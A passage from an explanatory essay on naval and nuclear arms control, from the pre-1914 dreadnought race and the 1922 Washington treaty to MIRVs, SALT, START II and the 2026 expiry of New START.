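The model also has only two players. Britain resisted inspection between the wars partly because it worried about France, which it had promised to defend against Germany. If inspectors had shown how weak British forces were, France might have stopped relying on that promise. A limit that is safe between two rivals may also leave one of them exposed to a third state that never signed it.

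## Why were battleships limited in 1922 but not before 1914?

Britain and Germany discussed limits on battleships several times before 1914 but never agreed on any. In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years. Battleships had grown larger by then, but they were still slow to build and hard to hide, so the explanation must lie mostly in who the rivals were and why each wanted a fleet.

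### What the *Dreadnought* changed

The British battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. According to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015), a modern battleship of 1905 displaced 13,000 tons and had four 12-inch guns. The *Dreadnought* displaced 18,000 tons and had ten, eight of which could fire to the same side. Her steam turbines could sustain almost 21 knots, while older ships typically made 15 to 18 and risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history website, her long-range firepower matched that of almost any two other ships. Later ships of the type became known as dreadnoughts. Navies counted them as capital ships, the heaviest class of warship, along with battlecruisers, which had similar guns but carried less armour to gain speed.

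Critics complained that Britain had thrown away its own advantage by building HMS *Dreadnought*. The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* puts the British lead at 25 first-class battleships when the ship entered service, but at one ship in the new class.

This comparison exaggerates the loss. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online notes that the American, Italian and Japanese navies already had plans for ships with only big guns. Older battleships would therefore have become outdated even if Britain had not built the first dreadnought. The first American ones were not ready until early 1910. Until rivals had dreadnoughts, Britain's older ships still outnumbered the ships they would have to fight.

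The older ships still mattered in 1912. Britain then had 31 pre-dreadnought battleships launched within the past fifteen years and Germany had 19, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of Parliament. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, said these ships gave Britain a great advantage (The Spectator, 1912). But they were ageing, and by March 1916 the same count would fall to 17 for Britain and 14 for Germany. The old lead thus shrank over about ten years, which gave Britain time to build a new one. *The Times* had already judged in 1910 that the *Dreadnought* was more of an evolution than a revolution, according to *Dreadnoughts and Super-Dreadnoughts* (Calouro, 2022).

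### Tirpitz's two-thirds fleet

Germany's challenge began before the *Dreadnought*. A navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 raised the target to 38 over seventeen years. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, for reasons that became known as the risk theory. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and Tirpitz believed that it could neither pay for so many nor find the crews. With fewer, Britain might still win, but it could lose so many ships that France and Russia could challenge it. Tirpitz reasoned that a sensible British government would therefore avoid a war with Germany and might even offer it bases and access to markets.

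Tirpitz therefore did not think he needed parity. He expected a weaker fleet both to deter Britain and to extract concessions from it.

Britain was able to pay for the naval race. Its naval budget was £40.6 million in 1910–11 (Hansard 1910), while Germany's was about £22 million in 1911–12 (Hansard 1912). The British government raised taxes to cover the cost. The German government found new taxes much harder to pass, and it also had a large army to support. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann adds that Britain kept making its ships bigger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to spend more on each ship as well as build more of them.

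The threat from other navies also disappeared. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, by which time Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet. No other power was left to take advantage of a British navy weakened by a battle with Germany. German pressure had helped bring this about, and Echevarria remarks that Germany had "coerced" Britain into a stronger position.

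Tirpitz's worst mistake was probably to assume Britain would bargain over sea power. "We are fed from the sea," Churchill told the House of Commons in 1912 (quoted in Mental Floss). Germany's army could still defend it if it lost its fleet, but Britain could not feed itself if it lost control of the sea. Britain therefore had good reason to outspend Germany at almost any price.

Britain had once aimed to match the next two largest navies combined. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, writes that the Admiralty realised in 1909 that it could not afford to build against both Germany and the United States. By 1912 Britain aimed to have 60 per cent more dreadnought battleships than Germany, a lead Churchill promised to maintain (Hansard, 1912). On paper, this standard allowed Germany 62.5 per cent of the British total, close to Tirpitz's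 target of 67 per cent.

| Date | Ships counted | Britain | Germany | German fleet as share of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1906 | Dreadnoughts in service | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| March 1912 | Completed battleships, armoured cruisers and battlecruisers launched after 1904 | 27 | 16 | 59% |
| 1912 | Pre-dreadnought battleships up to 15 years from launch | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| August 1914 | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service | 29 | 17 | 59% |
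| August 1914 | The same, including ships under construction | 45 | 26 | 58% |
| May 1916 | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers at the Battle of Jutland | 37 | 21 | 57% |

The two navies never reached parity on any of these counts. The March 1912 figures come from Hansard (1912), which lists 16 British battleships and 11 German ones. On battleships alone, Germany was slightly above Tirpitz's two-thirds, yet Britain made none of the concessions he had hoped for. The Anglo-German race is poor evidence about how equal rivals behave, but much better evidence that a fleet about 60 per cent as strong as a rival's may alarm the rival without restraining it.

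### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 Churchill's predecessor, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that Germany was building faster than it had announced. By 1911 Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts instead of nine, and Britain would have 16, according to the United Press Association's *Grave Situation*. According to The Spectator (1909), Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that Germany might be ahead by 13 to 10 in December 1910 and would have at least 21, perhaps 25, by July 1912. The German government had declared that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 until the end of 1912, according to Hansard (1909).

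Balfour's forecasts were far too high. In March 1912 Germany had the 16 ships in the table, including older types as well as dreadnoughts.

The dispute was about how fast Germany could build battleships, which was uncertain even if none were hidden. Factories could make guns, turrets and armour before a shipyard started on the hull. Britain built the *Dreadnought* in only 14 months, partly by using guns and turrets already made for other ships. German budgets did not show the rate of building either, because the law let the navy spend money assigned to one ship on another (Hansard, 1910). McKenna admitted that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building (The Spectator, 1909). Churchill later explained that his predecessor's most alarming comparison had concerned Germany's potential rate of building, which he called "a very important distinction" (Hansard, 1912).

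The government had budgeted for four large armoured ships that year. Politicians and newspapers warned that Britain would lose its supremacy without at least eight, and in July the government committed to the other four. Britain had doubled a year's programme in response to a German build-up that proved much slower than Balfour had forecast. This made Britain's lead safer and gave the German navy more to catch up with.

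### Why talks with Germany failed

British and German officials repeatedly explored a naval agreement between 1907 and 1912. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin while the German government was preparing another navy law. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for slower German building. Britain would only promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the new law went ahead.

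Dirk Bönker, a historian at Duke University, argues in 1914-1918-online that these talks could not have succeeded. Britain wanted to keep a clear lead at a lower cost. Germany's chancellors and most of its diplomats wanted better relations with Britain, but Tirpitz could block any deal. His fleet was useful to him only while it put pressure on Britain, and a treaty that confirmed British superiority would have removed that pressure. Shipbuilders, navy leagues and nationalist newspapers in both countries also opposed any serious cuts.

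Churchill then suggested a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start any new capital ships. In his example for 1913, Britain would drop five ships if Germany dropped the three it was expected to build. Bönker dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda. That may be too harsh, since Britain would have saved a great deal of money. But a holiday would also have preserved Britain's lead, and Germany had little reason to accept that from a rival it was trying to pressure.

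### Was the race real, and did it lead to war?

Some revisionist historians argue that the German fleet hardly worried the British Admiralty and that the real danger came from French and Russian armoured cruisers, which could attack British trade worldwide. In their account, Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, wanted to protect trade with battlecruisers and guard the British coast with submarines and other small torpedo craft. They see the German threat as mainly an argument for larger budgets. Angus Ross similarly argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher built the ship to demonstrate new technology and never meant to renew the line of battleships.

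Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of those in service facing Germany. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* he also criticizes the revisionists for tending to call Fisher's war plans a smokescreen when the plans contradict their theory, and for suggesting, when evidence for the theory is missing, that officials destroyed it. Only about 2 per cent of the Admiralty's files from the period survive, so some important papers may well be gone. But Seligmann is right that missing papers cannot by themselves support a theory about what they contained.

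The two sides are partly arguing about different years. According to Bönker, France, Russia and the cost of defending a worldwide empire influenced British policy more than Germany did until well after 1906. Germany became a central concern around 1908. The revisionists may be right about some of Fisher's early aims, but the ship orders and deployments from 1909 are very hard to explain without a race against Germany.

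The race's part in causing the war is less clear. By 1914 Britain had won it, and diplomats on both sides had learned to deal with each other despite it. Echevarria sees the arms race mainly as an effect of great-power rivalry, because the powers were using armaments to intimidate each other and would have been rivals anyway. Bönker agrees that the race did not cause the decision for war, but he thinks it spread distrust and left less room for diplomacy. He also argues that losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's future, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914. This argument is hard to establish, since German fears about the growth of the Russian army could have produced much of the same panic. The race's clearest contribution was to bring Britain closer to France and Russia, so that in 1914 Germany faced the coalition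 that Tirpitz had assumed could not form.

### The bargain of 1922

By 1921 Germany was no longer a naval rival. Its crews had scuttled most of the fleet in 1919. The largest navies now belonged to Britain, the United States and Japan, which had fought on the same side in the First World War. The US Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history, and Japan planned eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. All three countries were short of money, and many of their citizens wanted no more war.

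On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each country should scrap, including some still under construction. Balfour, who now led the British delegation, called the plan "bold and statesmanlike", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, in the same 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies. The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation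 of Armament* (1922).

Britain and the United States were meant to reach equal capital-ship tonnage gradually, as new ships replaced old ones. At first, Britain kept 22 capital ships totalling 580,450 tons, while the United States kept 18 totalling 500,650 tons.

The rules for scrapping made it difficult to return a ship to service. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio, along with either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target.

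Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, because its strategists doubted that they could win a war with 60. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The freeze applied to the United States in the Philippines and Guam, to Britain in Hong Kong, and to Japan in Formosa and several other island groups. It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet that attacked Japan would have to cross the ocean and fight without a strong base nearby. This made the two sides' chances in a war more equal than their tonnage, so a Japanese fleet of 60 per cent might be enough for defence.

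Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Katō admitted privately that Japan could not afford its sixteen ships and that he would be glad of a chance to drop them. These examples suggest that the treaty itself did not make governments peaceful. But even governments that wanted to save money had to worry about what their rivals would do, and the treaty let each country cut its fleet knowing that the others had accepted limits too.

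### How the powers checked each other

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection body. Governments had to tell each other when they started and finished a replacement ship, and its main dimensions. For other information they relied on naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, who seldom complained of having too little. Large warships were easy to count from outside, as Coe and Vaynman noted in their interwar case.

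The study concluded that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories", but Naval Gazing (2018) describes extensive cheating and calls Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. The two accounts differ mainly in how large a violation has to be to count. An attaché could see that a shipyard was building a cruiser but could not easily tell that it weighed more than declared. An overweight cruiser was a real breach, but a secret battleship would have mattered far more, and none appeared while the limits were in force.

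The freeze on Pacific bases was harder to check. Japan kept foreign naval observers out of the islands it had taken from Germany, and by the 1930s many American officers believed it was secretly fortifying them. Japanese records later gave no support to this suspicion, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The suspicion still helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep any agreement.

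The study also compared the naval treaties with the peace treaty that the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919. Germany had to admit foreign inspectors, yet it broke its limits far more often than the naval powers broke theirs. The study concluded that compliance depended mostly on whether states had negotiated the terms or had them imposed. However, Germany also had much more to gain from cheating, because its limits left it far weaker than its neighbours.

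### Why Britain accepted American equality

Britain had spent heavily to avoid naval equality with Germany but accepted it with the United States, partly because the German fleet had been a much greater danger. The American fleet was on the other side of an ocean, while much of Britain's east coast was closer to German naval bases than to British ones. A German fleet that controlled the North Sea could have supported an invasion.

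British governments had also decided long before 1922 not to fight the United States. According to Hall, Britain could not spare warships for a confrontation over Venezuela in 1895–96, even though the Americans had only three modern battleships. It later gave way to the United States over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. Britain had another reason to avoid a quarrel, because it could not defend Canada against a land invasion.

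Money mattered at least as much. In 1913 Britain produced only a quarter as much steel as the United States, and it came out of the war much poorer. It could outbuild Germany, but ministers doubted it could outbuild the Americans. Hall argues that the treaties let Britain hand naval supremacy to the United States while calling the arrangement parity. The Americans were slow to claim that supremacy because Congress repeatedly declined to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed.

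Japanese leaders reasoned similarly. Naval officials in Tokyo told Katō that 70 per cent was essential, but that Japan would lose the building race that would follow if the conference failed. According to Costlow, Katō thought Japan benefited from holding Britain and the United States to the ratio, even though Japan's own share was smaller. The stronger side usually needs a limit less. The United States could probably have won a race, but its voters and Congress did not want to pay for one.

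### Competition moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty allowed unlimited numbers of warships up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Navies soon began building cruisers up to these limits. Japan's cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than America's, and its navy intended them as substitutes for the battleships it could not build.

The three powers tried to extend the limits at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, while the United States wanted to apply the Washington ratio to smaller ships. Japan wanted a better ratio than it had for battleships.

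The Great Depression made saving money more urgent, and the United States, Britain and Japan reached a compromise in London in 1930. Japan could have nearly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften the heavy cruiser limit, the United States agreed to delay building some of its own, which would leave Japan with 72 per cent in 1935. Treaties now limited more than 70 per cent of the three navies' warships, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

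The compromise badly divided Japan. Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, fought it as a threat to the country's security and honour. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Hamaguchi was shot by a gunman soon afterwards and died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaties then pushed supporters out of the navy's leading posts.

The unequal ratio limited battleships for over a decade, but Japan's demand for parity helped to end it. Japan began to call for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused. They had interests in several oceans, whereas Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific, so equal totals would have made Japan the stronger power there. But many Japanese had come to see the ratio as a sign that the Western powers considered them inferior. In December 1934 Japan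 gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the treaty would end on 31 December 1936. In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference.

### The four tests in both periods

Before 1914, many people in Germany and Britain feared a surprise attack. Germans worried that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour, as it had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen in 1807, and British readers bought novels about a German invasion. Neither government launched such an attack, and the likely gains from striking first look small compared with the damage a great-power war would do. In 1922 the freeze on bases reduced those gains further in the Pacific.

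No sudden shift in naval power was coming before 1914 or in 1922. Before 1914 a dreadnought usually took years to build, and Britain could start its own once it learned of a German one. The Washington treaty of 1922 then fixed the capital-ship ratio for the three largest navies. By 1941 such a shift was coming. The United States had begun a huge building programme, and a Japanese government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked in December. This closely fits the model of preventive attack, though other disputes, especially over China, had already brought the two countries close to war.

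Costlow partly blames the treaties, because hopes for further agreements discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency instead blames the American failure to build up to the limits. The agency's explanation seems stronger for 1941, since the Washington limits had lapsed almost five years earlier, but expectations about future treaties probably contributed to the slow start to rearmament.

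Rivals could also detect serious cheating on battleships in time to respond, without intrusive inspections, both before 1914 and after 1922. They could still misjudge the pace of building, as in the scare of 1909, but the fourth test did not prevent an agreement in either period.

The Anglo-German race therefore passes the four tests almost as well as the Washington treaty does, yet it produced no limits. The tests assume that both sides would rather hold back together than race. Tirpitz did not want a limit that preserved British superiority, and Britain expected to win the race and would not accept a limit that threatened its lead. In 1922 Britain and Japan both expected to lose a race against the United States, and the Americans did not want to pay for one. By 1934 Japan's naval leaders were willing to risk the race against the United States that their predecessors had expected to lose.

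## Why did multiple warheads make equal missile forces less stable?

The naval powers could check compliance with the Washington treaty by counting battleships. By the 1960s, satellites had made missile silos just as easy to count. But in 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads, so the number of silos no longer showed how many targets a force could destroy. Two equal forces also became more dangerous to each other, because one missile could now destroy several of the other side's.

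### How a MIRV works

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each with its own target. The main rocket engines burn for only a few minutes, after which a small powered stage called the bus carries the warheads through space. The bus steers onto a path to the first target and releases a warhead, then changes speed and direction and releases another for the second. The American Polaris A-3, a submarine missile of 1964, already had three warheads, but they all fell around the same target.

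The United States developed MIRVs for two main reasons. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and extra warheads could overwhelm it. The US Air Force also had a growing list of Soviet targets, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had capped its Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles. MIRVs let the Air Force cover more targets without more missiles. Officials who wanted only to be sure of retaliating could therefore support MIRVs, and so could officials who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

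Dividing a missile's payload makes each warhead smaller, which might seem to make silos safer. Better accuracy more than made up for this. A common rule of thumb measures a warhead's effect on a hardened target as

Y^(2/3) / C²

where Y is the explosive yield and C is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

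### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it targets. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires one at every silo uses all its missiles to destroy 800, and its rival still has 200.

If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can send two at each of the rival's silos, which takes 2,000 warheads, or about 667 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2). The rival keeps about 40 missiles and the attacker keeps 333.

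| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads sent at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Missiles the attacker keeps | 0 | 333 |
| Missiles the victim keeps | 200 | 40 |
| Warheads the victim keeps | 200 | 120 |

The victim's 40 missiles still carry 120 warheads, so it loses less of its power to retaliate than the missile count suggests. The bigger change is that the attacker still has about 1,000 warheads, so it can threaten to strike the victim's cities if the victim retaliates. Because the two forces are equal, either side could do this to the other by firing first.

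A missile with m warheads, each sent at a different silo with probability p of destroying it, destroys m × p missiles on average. If that figure is below 1, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. With p at 0.8, a missile with one warhead destroys 0.8 missiles on average and a missile with two destroys 1.6, so adding a second warhead shifts the advantage to the attacker. Multiple warheads also make each silo a more valuable target.

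Schelling calculated that large equal forces were safer than small ones, but he assumed one warhead per missile. If each side had 800 missiles with three warheads each, an attacker would have almost exactly as many warheads as he calculated it would need for a successful first strike, though the defender's surviving missiles would also carry three each.

The example assumes that the attacker knows where every silo is, that all its missiles launch on command and that the victim has no missile defence. It also assumes that the two warheads aimed at each silo fail independently. If every failure came from a fault shared by both warheads, such as an error in the silo's recorded position, the second warhead would destroy no additional silos and 200 missiles would survive. The first explosion might also destroy the second warhead before it arrived.

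The most doubtful assumption is that the victim would wait for the warheads to land before launching its own missiles. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, which may be long enough for the victim to launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that Russia and the United States have for decades defended keeping missiles on high alert as a way to avoid losing them in their silos, and that China is moving towards a similar posture. A state that might launch on warning is less tempting to attack, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

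The example also leaves out submarines. Suppose each side keeps ten at sea, each carrying 16 missiles with three warheads per missile, and neither side can find the other's. That gives each side another 480 warheads. After the same attack on its silos, the victim has 600 warheads left, and the attacker cannot use its reserve to stop them from reaching its cities. The silos are as vulnerable as before, but the submarines give the victim a second-strike force that can still deter the attack.

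*The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that supporters of arms control for the sake of stability therefore regard large land-based missiles as destabilising, because such missiles can destroy each other, and missile submarines as stabilising, because they are hard to attack. MIRVs on submarines can help the defender, since each submarine that survives can retaliate against more targets. But Kristensen and Korda write that modern submarine missiles can be destabilising if deployed close to another country, because they could reach their targets much sooner than missiles launched from another continent.

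### Why the 1972 agreements limited defences but not MIRVs

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze land-based launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine launchers, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

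Missile defences worried supporters of stability because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the 120 warheads that survive a first strike in the example. A state with such a defence therefore has more reason to strike first. For this reason, the secretary of state, William Rogers, and the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith, wanted to ban defences. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build them. They expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than the Soviet one. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with twelve sites across the country.

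Congress brought the two camps together. In August 1969 the first phase of Safeguard survived a 50–50 Senate vote only because the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for no more than two sites in the near future and began to support a treaty limiting the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and the Soviet Union accepted them in principle.

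Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer because the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missile silos. In 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside the silos. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each side two sites, which the two governments later reduced to one.

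In April 1970, the American delegation also offered to ban MIRVs. Its proposal would have banned flight tests and deployment, with on-site inspections, but allowed production. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed flight tests, and it excluded inspectors.

Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States had been flight-testing MIRVs since August 1968, and the Soviet Union had not started. The American proposal to ban tests would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a reliable MIRV while the United States kept a design it had already flown. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up by testing, and neither side could have seen what the other's factories were making.

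Testing was the easiest stage of a multiple-warhead program to monitor from outside. Radar could track warheads as they separated in flight, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. A test ban imposed before either side had finished testing might therefore have worked without inspectors. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to new strategic deployments. The first Minuteman III missiles entered service that June, with three warheads each, and the Poseidon submarine missile followed in 1971 with about ten.

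Defences were easier to limit because they needed very large radars, which took years to build and were visible to satellites. Even so, the treaty needed detailed rules on radar power and on how each side could test its air-defence missiles. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard preferred to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing.

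Congress was also reluctant to pay for missile defences, whereas MIRVs were ready and gave the United States a lead, which made it easier for American officials to accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. MIRV deployment continued even after the ABM Treaty removed much of the original case for it. The treaty allowed each side only 200 interceptors, and the United States had more than 1,700 missiles.

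### What the American lead led to

The American lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. It eventually had 308 SS-18s with up to ten warheads each, or a total of about 3,080. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would have taken only 211 of these missiles. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 42 silos would have survived.

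In the late 1970s many American strategists warned of a "window of vulnerability", although most of the country's missile warheads were on submarines. The American lead in multiple warheads was short, as Huntington had expected leads in quality to be. The Soviet Union, which adopted them later, also gained more from them than the United States, which invented them.

Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. William Hyland, who had worked on SALT for him, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of the talks. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended a small missile with a single warhead, partly because it would be a less valuable target.

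These regrets assume that a ban was possible, which is doubtful. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a test ban while it was behind, and the Nixon administration had attached a demand for inspectors that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. But the Americans did not try very hard to find out whether one was possible, and within a decade they were worrying about Soviet missiles that an early test ban would have made far less dangerous.

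### Did the superpowers accept mutual vulnerability?

The ABM Treaty left both populations almost undefended, so it can look like a decision to accept mutual vulnerability. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought such acceptance was the only sensible policy. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, superiority no longer brought any benefit, and leaders had strong reasons to avoid crises. He knew that American planners still targeted Soviet forces and sought advantages over them, but he thought this was a mistake.

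Brendan Green and Austin Long describe a large American effort to track Soviet submarines and locate mobile missiles. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), they argue that Soviet leaders in the later Cold War doubted their own forces would survive. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. They later argued that better sensors and accuracy were making nuclear forces everywhere harder to protect.

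The history of the ABM Treaty supports these critics. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until Congress would pay for American ones. The search for an advantage continued after the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* (2025) notes that the American nuclear reviews of 2018 and 2022 both included limiting damage if deterrence failed as an aim. One way to limit damage is to destroy enemy weapons before they launch.

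The two sides disagree mostly about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter. If an attacker in the example could also sink nine of the ten submarines, the victim would have 168 warheads left instead of 600. Jervis would say this makes no practical difference, because no gain could be worth the loss of dozens of cities. His critics reply that a leader who expects to suffer much less than the rival may take more risks in a crisis, and that the rival will build more weapons to prevent this.

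The evidence is much stronger on what the superpowers built than on what their leaders would have dared to do. Neither attacked the other, even when it had a large advantage on paper, so Jervis was probably right that mutual vulnerability makes leaders cautious about attacking. But both kept paying for accurate missiles, better sensors and new defences despite this vulnerability, which is hard to explain if they thought superiority was pointless.

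A similar argument now concerns China. The Arms Control Association cites a 2020 forecast of China's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. By 2025, China would have more than a 90 per cent chance of landing at least one warhead on the United States if its forces had been on full alert, and a 40 per cent chance if they had been on normal daily alert. The forecast predates the discovery of China's new silo fields, so it probably understates China's present ability to retaliate. The association sees fear of a disarming strike as one reason for China's build-up, and argues that the United States should accept mutual vulnerability with China.

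### A ban that never took effect

After the Cold War, both governments tried to reverse the 1970 decision. START II, which presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, allowed them on submarines, and limited each side to 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads. In the example, the treaty would return the silos to one warhead each and keep the submarines that make retaliation certain.

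The US Senate approved START II in 1996, but the Russian parliament waited until April 2000. Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles than the United States did, and it would have needed hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to match the number of US warheads. Russia also made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty staying in force.

The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Officials in the Defense Department and on Nixon's National Security Council staff had insisted on this clause over the Soviet delegation's objections so that the United States could build larger defences later. President George W. Bush used the clause, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

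The United States finished removing the extra warheads from its land-based missiles in 2014. It had argued in its 2010 nuclear review that this would make the nuclear balance more stable, according to CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*. Russia kept multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, but the United States could remove its own anyway because so many of its warheads were on submarines.

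### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, did not ban MIRVs. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to a fact sheet from NTI, an American non-profit organisation. Within those limits, each side could choose how many warheads to put on each missile.

The two sides therefore had to check warheads as well as launchers. The treaty allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Moscow had refused to consider such inspections in 1970. Every missile had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.

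Russia suspended these measures in early 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States followed. Both said they would keep to the numerical limits. Deep Cuts' *After New START* judged that satellites could probably still check the limits on launchers, but that the warhead limit would be much harder to verify. The American government nevertheless had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

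In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The press reported an informal deal to stay within the limits for six months, but Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that such a deal had no agreed definitions and no verification. Later that year, the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) stated that the two countries had neither a treaty nor a mutual understanding on the size of their strategic forces.

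### Putting the warheads back

Both countries can now add warheads to missiles they already have, which specialists call uploading. Estimates of how many vary with what the analysts count:

- The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that the United States could add just under 2,000 warheads and Russia about 1,100, according to the Arms Control Association.
- *Life after New START* puts the American total after uploading at about 3,500 deployed warheads.
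- NIPP (2025), a think tank that favours uploading, counts only missiles. It gives a rise from about 960 to 1,626 warheads on submarines and from about 400 to 1,000 on land.

The United States has more room to add warheads, but Russia may be able to add them faster. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, said in January 2026 that Russia had never stopped deploying missiles with MIRVs and could "sprint away from us", according to Russia Matters. FAS notes that American submarines would have to return to port in turn to take on more warheads, although bomber bases could receive extra weapons very quickly. Cost is not much of an obstacle. CSIS cites a 2020 estimate that adding warheads up to an earlier treaty's limits would have a one-time cost of about $100 million.

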